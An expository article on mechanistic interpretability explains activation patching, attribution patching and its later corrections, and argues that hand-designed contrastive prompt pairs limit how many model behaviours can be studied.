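# Contrastive prompt pairs and the scalability of causal interventions in interpretability

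## How causal interventions locate a behaviour inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Nobody designs these computations. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network predicts text well, but leaves no record of what each number does. To find the parts responsible for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, researchers alter something inside the model while it runs and measure how much the output changes. Such an intervention gives evidence about causes that observation alone can't, because an internal value may rise and fall with the output even if the model never uses it.

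Most of these experiments need two prompts, called a contrastive pair. The model shows the behaviour on the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt differs only in the respect under study, so that the behaviour disappears or the answer changes. Researchers usually have to design new pairs for each behaviour, which limits how many behaviours they can study. The other limit was the computation required, which researchers have since reduced a great deal.

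### The model as a graph

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector starts a running sum at the token's position, called the residual stream. The model's later components read from the stream and add their output to it. These components are attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which transform the information at a single position. A component's activation is the vector it outputs at one token position for one input. At the end, the model converts the stream at the last position into a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next.

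GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019 and now the field's standard test model, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer. Every component adds its output to the same sum, so that output reaches every later component directly. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the connections between them. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small. The graph has only 158 nodes (144 heads, 12 MLP layers, the input and the output), but it has many edges because each head has three separate inputs, each with its own edge from every earlier node. These inputs are the query and key, which determine where the head looks, and the value, which determines what it copies.

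A circuit is a subgraph of these components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. Researchers hope the subgraph is small enough for a person to understand.

### Activation patching on one sentence

The best-studied example is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a competent model continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose this task because it has a simple solution that a person can state: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's (here, "Mary" minus "John"). Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of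 3.56 means that the model assigns the correct name about 35 times the probability of the repeated one.

Activation patching finds out which components produce that difference. It takes three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence above, and the experimenter records the logit difference.
2. In the corrupted run, a third name replaces the second "John": "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave an apple to". Neither of the first two names now occurs twice, so "Mary" and "John" are about equally likely and the logit difference drops to around zero. The experimenter saves the activations of all components.
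3. In the patched run, the model processes the clean sentence again, but when the computation reaches one chosen component, the experimenter overwrites its activation with the one saved from the corrupted run. Everything after that point recomputes as usual, and the experimenter reads off the new logit difference.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run and 0.2 in the corrupted run, and that patching one particular head brings it down to 2.1. The normalised effect of that head is

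$$\frac{4.0 - 2.1}{4.0 - 0.2} = \frac{1.9}{3.8} = 0.5$$

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that patching this one head did as much damage as corrupting the whole prompt. A negative effect means that the head was working against the correct answer. The effects of different heads don't have to add up to 1, because if one head passes information to another, both can show an effect of 0.5 for the same information.

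The experimenter then repeats the patched run for each remaining component in the model. The experimenter can also copy in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, which can pick out different components.

Activation patching goes by several names, which can make the literature look more varied than it is. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, resample ablation, causal tracing and causal mediation analysis. The last term comes from the general study of cause and effect, where it means measuring how much of one variable's influence on another passes through a third. Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis to gender bias in language models in 2020.

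Copying a component's activations from a matched prompt gives a more specific test than switching the component off. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations on this prompt carry many facts, including that the text is English, that it is about a landmark, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Switching a component off disturbs the output if the component matters to any of them. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence changes only the language. The choice of prompt pair therefore determines what the experiment tests. The experiment will miss any component that does the same thing on both prompts, however much the model relies on it.

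### Ablation, and the contrast hidden in it

Switching off a component is called ablation. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the usual average output as a kind of constant. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of texts. Resample ablation substitutes its output on another input, which is the same as activation patching from the corrupted prompt.

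Mean ablation also relies on a contrast, though a less obvious one, which comes from the reference set used to compute the average. Wang and colleagues did not average over their own task sentences, because a name always occurs twice in them and the average would have preserved the information they wanted to remove. They had to devise a reference set of sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that averaging would preserve the grammar and remove the repetition.

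### From components to a circuit

Activation patching on a whole component shows that the component matters, but not how its influence reaches the output. An attention head may affect the output directly or only through a later head. Path patching distinguishes these cases by replacing what one component sends along a chosen path while leaving what it sends elsewhere unchanged. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Wang and colleagues introduced the technique, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later extended it to any set of paths.

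Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits, using the three-name sentences as the corrupted inputs, and found that three heads in the last layers were responsible for most of the logit difference. These heads attended mainly to "Mary" and seemed to copy whatever they attended to. To check, the researchers computed what the heads would write if they attended to an arbitrary name. That name was among the five top-scoring tokens in over 95% of samples, against less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name mover heads. Next they patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four more heads, which keep the name movers from attending to "John". These four heads depend on others that detect the repetition.

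The finished circuit had 26 attention heads in seven classes, covering 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position. Some heads pushed the output away from the correct answer. Others, the backup name movers, took over the job of the regular name movers only when the researchers disabled those heads. Backup heads are a problem for any method that works by removing components, since they make the removed component look less important than it was. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups restore about 0.7 of the lost effect, which leaves the measured effect smaller but still detectable.

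This was slow, skilled work on one behaviour of one small model. It left out the MLP layers, and the circuit failed the researchers' hardest test.

The usual test of a circuit is faithfulness: the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Write $m$ for the metric (here the logit difference), $G$ for the full graph, $C$ for the circuit and $\varnothing$ for the empty circuit, in which the experimenter has ablated everything. Then

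$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Researchers commonly measure $m(\varnothing)$ with activations from the corrupted prompt, which makes it equal to the whole model's score on that prompt. In the invented example, $m(G)$ is 4.0 and $m(\varnothing)$ is 0.2. If the model still scores 3.4 when only the circuit runs on clean activations, faithfulness is (3.4 − 0.2) / (4.0 − 0.2), or 0.84. Researchers who measure it this way use the contrastive pair both to find the circuit and to evaluate it.

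Hanna and colleagues point out that a high faithfulness score does not prove that a circuit is complete, because a circuit can match the model's performance while lacking components that lower performance. They still argue that faithfulness is a better measure than the one used in earlier studies, which counted the components an automatically found circuit shares with one found by hand. They compared the circuits for two tasks, naming a country from its capital and naming the category of a word. The circuits shared 58% of their combined nodes, a figure that does not show how differently each performed on the other's task. The category circuit achieved a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, while the country circuit achieved only 0.2 on the category task.

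### Cutting the number of runs

Exact patching requires a separate forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) to test each connection on each prompt pair. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 pairs, that is more than 32 million runs. Larger models have more connections, and each run takes more computation.

Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The algorithm starts from the output and works back through the graph, patching in the corrupted activation at each edge. If the output changes by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge; otherwise it keeps it. The search is greedy because the algorithm never reconsiders an edge it has removed. Researchers no longer had to decide at every step which edges to keep, but ACDC still ran the model once for each edge it tested. In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues proposed Edge Pruning, which turned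 the search into an optimisation problem. It gives every edge an adjustable weight between the clean and the corrupted activation. Gradient descent then pushes as many edges as possible towards the corrupted activation while keeping the output close to the full model's.

Attribution patching, a different shortcut that Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, did more to change practice. It estimates the effect of a patch without carrying it out. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) built a circuit discovery method on it, edge attribution patching (EAP), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the input of $v$ is a sum that includes $u$'s activation, $z_u$. Patching the edge replaces $z_u$ with the activation from the corrupted run, $z'_u$, so the input of $v$ shifts by exactly $z'_u - z_u$. Multiplying this shift by the output's sensitivity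 to small changes in the input of $v$ gives the estimated effect.

To fix the signs, define the loss as minus the metric, $L = -m$, so that a rise in the loss is a fall in the logit difference. The score of an edge on clean prompt $x$ is then

$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(x)$$

where $\nabla_v L(x)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$, the sensitivity just mentioned. A positive score means that corrupting the edge should raise the loss, so the edge supports the behaviour. With invented numbers again, and an activation that consists of a single number: if it is 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is −0.8, the score is (−1.5) × (−0.8) = 1.2. The method predicts that patching this edge would lower the logit difference by 1.2.

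This method needs fewer passes because a single backward pass, which works back from the loss through the whole network, gives the gradient at every component at once. Scoring all 32,491 edges takes only a forward pass on each prompt in a pair and a backward pass on the clean one. For 1,000 pairs, that is 3,000 passes instead of 32 million. Syed and colleagues then ranked the edges by the absolute value of their scores and kept the top $k$ as the circuit.

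### Where the straight line goes wrong

EAP approximates the output as changing linearly between the two activations, with the slope measured at the clean one. Networks are nonlinear, so this estimate can be wrong. If the loss is flat at the clean activation but steep further along, the gradient and the score are both near zero, even though a real patch would have a large effect.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ, is an extreme case. Conmy and colleagues had recommended it as a metric because it suits any task. But before any patch, the divergence between the model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero throughout the model and EAP gives every edge a score of zero. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using task-specific metrics.

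Hanna and colleagues attacked the flat-slope problem with an older technique, integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, takes the gradient at several points on the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and averages them:

$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{K}(x - x')\right)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, and the model runs on blends of the two. Hanna and colleagues used $K = 5$, so the method needs about five times as many gradient computations as EAP but still far less computation than exact patching.

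The researchers tested both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small and compared the results with circuits built from exact patching scores. On subject–verb agreement (continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are"), EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. Many of the heads EAP selected had no selected edge leading into them, so they received only corrupted input. Once the researchers removed such disconnected parts, nothing remained of the circuits with 100 and 200 edges. EAP-IG did not have this problem. On naming a country from its capital, its faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher than EAP's at every circuit size. On indirect object identification, though, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

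Oddly, EAP-IG's estimates of effect size were not consistently closer than EAP's to the true values. But its scores correlated better with the true effects (above 0.8 on every task), and it was better at identifying the few dozen most important edges, which seems to be what a faithful circuit requires. Accurate estimates and faithful circuits are therefore separate goals.

### Corrections of 2025 and 2026

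One way to repair attribution patching is to replace the gradient term in its formula. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation instead, an established method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The backward pass treats certain troublesome operations, such as the rescaling of the stream before each layer, as multiplication by a constant. The method still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The paper compares both methods' estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs for indirect object identification. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

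The improvement is smaller elsewhere. For the attention outputs of GPT-2 small, RelP did slightly worse than plain attribution patching (correlations of 0.962 and 0.979). On Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the comparison, RelP's correlation was only 0.55 to 0.62, depending on the type of component. Attribution patching did worse, at 0.23 to 0.47, but a correlation of 0.6 is still a weak basis for claims about individual components.

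Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, asked where the error comes from. Their answer is that most of it arises in the layers after the patched component, as they respond to the change. The curvature at the component itself has almost nothing to do with it: across three model families the correlation between the two was 0.04, and a correction from local curvature made the estimates worse than no correction. The remedy is to add the next term of the expansion that attribution patching cuts off after the first. With $\delta = z' - z$ for the change in one component's activation, the estimated change in loss becomes

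$$\Delta L \approx \delta^\top \nabla L + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. Nobody has to compute the whole matrix. The product $H\delta$ takes one additional backward pass. When the change is too large for a single step, one can divide it into several smaller steps and correct each of them.

Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of those effects. For indirect object identification on Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell from 19.78% to 8.42% with a single correction and to 3.54% with five steps. On Pythia-410M, the single correction overshot and raised the error from 22.34% to 47.48%, while five steps reduced it to 18.03%. The error hardly improved for factual recall, falling from 60.82% to 56.93% on Gemma-2-9B.

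Errors of this size can cause researchers to miss important heads. In GPT-2, a head that earlier work had identified as a detector of repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have missed it. The correction moved it up to 12th.

The newest proposal, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), builds on the observation that the errors for many components have the same sign on a given prompt. The method patches a small, representative sample of neurons exactly and uses the remaining exact measurements to check the largest estimates. It then adds the sample's median error to the estimate for every neuron it has not measured exactly. With 256 exact measurements per layer on Gemma-2-9B, the error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same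 computing time went entirely into checking the largest estimates.

The same errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so a set of calibration prompts can be used to correct a component's average effect on later ones. For factual completion, this reduced the error in the averages by 75% to 79%. For indirect object identification on Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because the cases measured for calibration were unrepresentative. Where the correction helps, Zhang and colleagues project that after 500 to 2,700 prompts it saves more compute than the calibration requires. Each of those prompts needs a contrasting partner, so the method that uses the least compute requires a large supply of pairs.

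*APP* (Andersen, Rudman et al., 2025) keeps exact path patching but applies it to fewer heads. Its method, accelerated path patching, first discards heads that look irrelevant by a quickly computed score, which multiplies a head's weights by the difference between its inputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. Because some heads matter on both prompts alike, it then adds the heads that an ordinary pruning method would keep. This shrinks the search by 56% on average and cuts computation by 60% to 93%. The resulting circuits recover somewhat less of the model's behaviour, 70.42% on average against 76.00% for full path patching, and some losses are larger. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 Large, the accelerated method found 92 heads instead of 193, and performance fell from 92.60% to 68.33%.

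These results indicate that estimates for simple tasks have become much better with little extra compute, on models of up to about 9 billion parameters and in one case 32 billion, although factual recall remains difficult for some of the corrections. The methods cannot be ranked from these results because one group reports correlations, another the error on five heads, and a third the error over thousands of neurons. Most of the results also concern single components in isolation, and Zhang and colleagues note that a low error there does not guarantee a faithful circuit once many components change together.

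None of this work removes the need for a contrastive pair of prompts. The formulas for EAP, EAP-IG, RelP and the second-order correction all contain the term $z' - z$, the difference between a component's activations on two prompts, which can't be computed without a corrupted prompt. Accelerated path patching already needs the pair at the pruning stage. For most of the tasks in these studies (indirect objects, subject–verb agreement, dates, facts), earlier researchers had worked out suitable pairs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list their reliance on predefined pairs and single-token answers as a limit of their study, and they leave behaviours without a known counterfactual prompt to future work.

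## What a usable contrastive pair must satisfy, and why people build it

In the indirect object task, replacing the second "John" with "Sally" produces the corrupted prompt. This edit works because it meets six conditions. It changes one relevant feature, the repetition of "John". It keeps the number of tokens the same, and the two candidate names are single tokens. GPT-2 small almost always answers the clean prompt correctly, the corrupted prompt is ordinary English, and the edit greatly reduces the logit difference. For many other behaviours, an edit that meets some of these conditions violates another, so designing a pair takes time.

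### Six conditions on a pair

A patch carries over whatever differs between the two prompts, so if two things differ, the experiment can't show which of them a component responds to. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with several corruptions of the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the correct answer from Mary to John, but it also moves the answer from the second name in the sentence to the first. The patch will pick out components that track either change. Exchanging the two names throughout the sentence also makes John the answer but keeps the answer in second place, so the patch picks out only components that track the name itself. Heimersheim and Nanda advise small variations when searching for components. For testing a finished circuit, they recommend a wide set of prompts that varies every feature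 in the hypothesis, so one kind of pair is seldom enough for a whole study.

The tokens must also line up. Patching copies the activation at, say, the tenth token of one prompt to the tenth token of the other, which assumes that both tokens play the same part in the sentence. If the replacement name splits into two tokens, every later word shifts by one place, and the experimenter pastes the activation for "gave" over the activation for "an". The output may then change a great deal only because the activations are in the wrong place. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, therefore uses only names that are a single token in every model tested.

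Single-token answers matter for a different reason. The logit difference compares only two candidates for the next token. If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, and the answer is 42 on the clean prompt and 47 on the corrupted one, both answers begin with "4", so the logit difference is zero whatever the model has computed. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 split numbers into digits. Mueller and colleagues left both out of the arithmetic part of their circuit comparison and ran it on Llama-3.1 8B, which treats numbers like 42 as single tokens.

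If the model can't do the task, there is no behaviour to locate. GPT-2 small correctly answered only 6% of the benchmark's simplest multiple-choice questions and none of its addition problems. The model must also answer the corrupted prompt correctly, or the saved activations won't belong to the contrasting answer. This failure is easier to overlook. Qwen-2.5 answered 73% of a set of easy science questions correctly, but only 26% when random letters replaced the option labels A to D.

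However, a circuit found using only prompts that the model answers correctly may not explain the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often a circuit gives the same answer as the full model, separately for right and wrong answers. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with mean ablation, four circuits from different methods matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its wrong ones. The hand-built circuit of Wang and colleagues matched 15.2% of the wrong answers.

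Including errors in the data doesn't remove the gap. For Gemma-2 on a set of harder science questions, 38% of the examples used for discovery were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges preserved 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Some of the gap arises because errors tend to be near-ties, which any small disturbance can change. When the researchers compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, several gaps on the science questions narrowed, but those on indirect objects persisted. In a follow-up on the hand-built circuit, restoring 63 omitted combinations of head and position raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while the share for right answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. The usual procedure had therefore left out computations that could be found.

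The corrupted prompt should also be text that the model can process normally. Otherwise the patch may carry over the model's reaction to the odd text. The benchmark's questions about the colour of an object are a good example. The prompt supplies the answer ("Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat?"), and Llama-3.1 8B chose the right option 92% of the time. When the noun was changed, so that a banana was described as pink, accuracy fell to 70%, although the prompt still supplied the answer. When the colour was changed too, so that the banana was yellow, accuracy was 96%. With only 50 questions in the test set, differences of a few points mean little, but a 22-point drop probably isn't chance. The false statement seems to bring in what the model has learned about bananas, which nobody meant to vary. Gemma-2 lost only 8 points on the same prompts and Qwen-2.5 lost none, so a prompt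 that works for one model may be unsuitable for another.

Finally, the two prompts must produce clearly different scores, because faithfulness divides by that difference. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, which looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to one particular question, show what happens when the difference is small. They scored a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a marketing question by the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the others. The score was −0.04 on the clean prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, and a candidate circuit scored 0.10. Its faithfulness is then

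$$\frac{0.10 - (-0.16)}{-0.04 - (-0.16)} = \frac{0.26}{0.12} \approx 2.2$$

which would mean that the circuit preserves more than twice the behaviour of the full model. On another question the model scored higher on the corrupted prompt (0.39) than on the clean one (0.17), so the supposed corruption had helped it. Wu and Barez propose a score that can't leave the range from 0 to 1. It still divides by the same difference, though, so when the contrast is weak, a small deviation from the model is enough to bring the score down to zero.

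### One pair, three uses

Researchers use the pair in three ways. First, they score components using the difference $z' - z$, in methods such as EAP. Second, they use the pair to define the metric, which in the benchmark is the logit difference between the correct answers to the clean and corrupted prompts. A component that raises both logits equally, for example by promoting numbers in general, has no effect on this difference. Third, they use the pair to test faithfulness, usually taking both the replacement activations and the zero point from the corrupted prompt.

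As a result, a circuit can pass the test even when it omits a component the behaviour depends on. Suppose a necessary component has the same activation on both prompts. Its score is zero, so the circuit omits it. The test then replaces its activation with the identical one from the corrupted prompt. The component still contributes to the behaviour, so omitting it doesn't lower the circuit's faithfulness.

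Some of the benchmark's results suggest that reusing one pair also affects comparisons between methods. Mueller and colleagues ran three versions of EAP, which took replacement activations from corrupted prompts, from averages over a dataset, or from fixed vectors trained to disturb the model as little as possible. They measured how far the faithfulness of each version's circuits was from 1 across a range of circuit sizes, so 0 is the best score. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, corrupted prompts scored 0.03, averages 0.28 and trained vectors 0.29. The researchers expected this because the evaluation also ablated with corrupted prompts. They also trained a small six-layer model to contain a known circuit and checked, without any ablation, how well each version ranked the true edges above the others. Here 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and averages (0.78) and trained vectors (0.77)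 did slightly better than corrupted prompts (0.73). One small model can't settle the matter, but part of the advantage of paired prompts may come from their use in the evaluation.

### How MIB built pairs for four tasks

Mueller and colleagues wrote several kinds of corrupted prompt for each task, from four for the science questions to nine for the colour questions. The table shows one of each.

| Task | Clean prompt | Answer | Corrupted prompt | Answer | Clean prompts in the dataset |
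|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | "Nick and John … Nick offered a nail to" | John | "Nick and John … Bob offered a nail to" | none | 40,000 |
| Arithmetic | "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" | 91 | "The sum of 42 and 29 is:" | 71 | about 75,000 |
| Colour questions | "What color is salmon meat?" with options A to D | D | the same question with options 1 to 4 | 4 | 260 |
| Science questions | "How does a tiger get stripes?" with options A to D | D | the same question with options 1 to 4 | 4 | about 7,500 |

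For indirect objects, a program filled 43 sentence templates from lists of 166 names, 319 objects and 247 places. ChatGPT suggested some of this material, and the researchers checked its suggestions by hand. The arithmetic prompts were even easier to build because the researchers could enumerate all pairs of one-digit and two-digit numbers and insert them into six phrasings.

In arithmetic, it is hard to vary only one thing. The corrupted prompt in the table changes both numbers entirely, so researchers can use it to find the components that handle the numbers, but not those that perform the steps of the addition. A more targeted corruption in the dataset changes only one digit, turning 27 + 64 into 24 + 64, but this also removes the carry, because 7 + 4 exceeds 9 and 4 + 4 does not. No edit can change the carry alone, since the carry depends on the last digits. Researchers can instead compare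 pairs like 27 + 64 and 24 + 64 with pairs that change a last digit but keep the carry, such as 27 + 64 and 28 + 64. Only someone who already suspects that the model carries would think to make this comparison.

The colour questions come from a list of objects with an agreed typical colour, so there are far fewer of them. Two of the corruptions change the noun or the colour, but the correct letter remains D. A metric that compares answer letters can't detect these changes, so that leaves only changes of format, which reorder the options or relabel them. The science questions come from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a collection of grade-school exam questions, and have no common template. For these, Mueller and colleagues dropped the changes of meaning and kept the changes of format.

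Wu and Barez object that pairs that switch the answer labels between letters and numbers identify the wrong components. The model has to work out that tigers inherit their stripes with either set of labels. Components that recall this fact do the same thing on both prompts, so patching can't detect them. Only the labels differ, so the resulting circuit should consist mainly of components that match an answer to its label. This criticism follows directly from how patching works, and it also applies to pairs that reorder the options, since the same fact is correct in either order.

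Their own corruption keeps the options and replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" This removes information the model needs, so the components that connect the question to the options should now show an effect. But the new pair breaks other conditions. One of their example questions, about two girls pulling on a rope, has 40 words and its replacement has six, so the tokens don't line up without a further step. The model can also often guess from the options alone, or prefer an option because of its position, which makes the contrast smaller. The pair also can't distinguish between reading the question, recalling the fact and comparing the options, since all three depend on the question.

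### Refusal, instructions and open-ended writing

Even a hard multiple-choice question can be answered with a single letter, but the behaviours people most want to understand in a chat model rarely appear in such a short reply.

A contrastive pair for studying refusal might use the clean prompt "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?", which the model refuses to answer, and a corrupted prompt that replaces "poison" with "photograph". This one-word change removes the harm but also changes the topic. A component that responds to any mention of poison would show a difference between the prompts, even though it would respond the same way to a question about how to treat a poisoned dog. A second set of pairs, with harmless questions about poison, could separate harm from topic, but a person has to think of adding it.

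The metric is also a problem. A refusal may open with "I" or "Sorry", and a helpful reply with "To", "First" or "I". The logit difference between two such openings measures how the reply begins, which usually correlates with whether the model refuses. But a model can begin politely and then refuse, or apologise and then help.

Contrastive pairs for instruction following range from easy to very hard to build. "Answer in French" and "Answer in Spanish" make a nearly ideal pair because the first word of the reply usually reveals the language. "Answer in exactly three sentences" and "Answer in exactly five sentences" are harder to compare. Whether the model complies only becomes clear at the end of its reply, and by then the two replies contain different words, so their tokens no longer correspond. The experimenter can avoid this by writing three sentences, placing them after both prompts, and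 measuring whether the model ends its reply there. That pair meets all six conditions, but it tests only how the model decides to stop, not how it plans a reply of the right length.

Even that workaround is usually unavailable for open-ended writing. If the behaviour is writing a sad story, no particular next word is correct, so someone has to rate the whole text. The rating varies from one sample to the next, and a patch at an early token can change every word after it.

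The nearest evidence on longer texts comes from *chain-of-thought*, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Researchers corrupt parts of this reasoning to find out which steps the answer depends on. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) warns that the result may instead depend on where the reasoning states the answer. If the reasoning ends with "the answer is 12", corrupting the end changes the text that the model can copy, regardless of which steps the model relied on. As a control, the paper proposes removing that sentence and repeating the experiment. If the most sensitive position moves, the first result was due to the placement of the answer. These experiments corrupt text rather than activations, but the same mistake is easy to make with long contrastive pairs, because they differ in more places than the experimenter has in mind.

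### Testing a hypothesis requires a predicted answer

So far the experimenter has needed to know only that the answer should change, but some researchers want to know whether the model represents a particular intermediate quantity, such as the carry in an addition. They first propose an algorithm and then search the activations for its variables, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". *Causal Abstraction* (2023), by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, supplies the theory. They point out that a simple algorithm that gives the right answers is often easy to write but may have nothing to do with what happens inside the model. The test is whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the model.

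Mueller and colleagues give the example of two prompts, "17+25=", where the last digits add up to 12 and the carry is 1, and "30+47=", where the carry is 0. If the algorithm is run on the first prompt but with the carry from the second, it outputs 32 instead of 42. If the model computes a carry in the same way, then moving the right part of its activation from the second prompt into the first should also make it output 32. Neither prompt has 32 as its correct answer, so this prediction has to come from the proposed algorithm rather than from running the unmodified model.

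The right part need not be a single neuron or attention head, since a quantity can be spread over many numbers in the activation. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, looks for it by training. With $z$ for the activation on the first prompt and $z'$ for the activation on the second, it builds the mixed activation

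$$\hat{z} = R^\top \big( P R z' + (I - P) R z \big)$$

Here $R$ is a rotation, which re-expresses the activation in new coordinates, $P$ keeps the first $k$ of these coordinates and sets the others to zero, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The method takes $k$ coordinates from the second prompt and the rest from the first, then rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make the model's output on $\hat{z}$ match the algorithm's prediction as often as possible. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains, these predictions are the training labels. Every swap used in training therefore needs a predicted answer. Researchers then report the share of new swaps on which the model's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

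The predictions also affect the choice of prompts. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues proposed that the model first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. In the tiger question, the correct option is fourth and its letter is D. Suppose the second prompt reorders the options so that the correct one is second, but keeps the letters A to D. Swapping in the second prompt's position should then change the answer to B, and so should swapping in its letter, so the experiment can't tell the two variables apart. If the second prompt also has new letters (D, H, M, E), swapping in its position should still give B, the second letter of the first prompt, while swapping in its letter should give H. The pair therefore needs two differences to distinguish the variables, contrary to the rule for locating components.

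In its original paper, DAS achieved perfect agreement, but on a task with an obvious algorithm. The benchmark's results are mixed. For the position of the answer in the colour questions, agreement in Gemma-2 averaged 79% and reached 96% in the best layer. For the carry in Llama-3.1, it averaged 52%, with a best of 66%, and in Gemma-2 it was no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues say the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a form that a rotation can't isolate. A failure can therefore mean that the hypothesis is wrong or the search is inadequate, and the experiment doesn't show which.

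Plain DAS also requires a manual search for $k$. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns $k$ along with the rotation, which saves a good deal of computation. The researcher still has to supply the algorithm and its predictions.

### The case for a human bottleneck

The claim that hand-made pairs limit interpretability research rests on four premises, and they aren't equally strong.

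The first premise is that causal attribution needs a contrast. This is hard to dispute in one sense, because a component can only make a difference relative to some alternative, but that alternative doesn't have to be a matched prompt. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library with 13 discovery algorithms, of which 11 require contrastive pairs and two need only clean prompts. The premise therefore describes most current methods rather than a general rule.

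The second premise is that a good contrast needs someone who knows what should vary. The examples above support this. Nobody would isolate the carry without having thought about how addition works, and for the science questions, simply changing labels produced pairs that other researchers reject. But that "someone" could in principle be a language model. ChatGPT already supplied names and objects for the benchmark, although people decided what they were for.

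This work doesn't always have to be repeated for a new behaviour, because pairs can carry over between tasks with the same format. The benchmark's science questions took their corruptions from the colour questions, and Wu and Barez used the same replacement question for science exams and for nine subjects from law to astronomy. But a contrast general enough to fit every subject doesn't separate the steps involved in any one of them.

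The fourth premise, that there are many behaviours of interest, is the hardest to test because nobody has a list of them. A chat model translates, summarises, refuses, flatters and writes code, and each of these could count as one behaviour or many, depending on how finely we divide them.

One objection to the argument is that pairs are cheap. After Mueller and colleagues had written 43 templates, a program could produce 40,000 sentences. This is correct, but it concerns the cost per pair, and the argument is about the cost per behaviour. If $B$ is the number of behaviours, $d$ the cost of designing a contrast for one of them, $n$ the number of pairs for each and $c$ the cost of one additional pair, then

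$$\text{total cost} = B\,(d + n c)$$

Templates bring $c$ close to zero, but the total is still $B \times d$. Producing prompts faster reduces only the second term, so studying many more behaviours requires reducing $d$ or finding a method that doesn't need the design. For tasks without a template, such as the science questions, $c$ isn't negligible either if the contrast must concern the content of each question.

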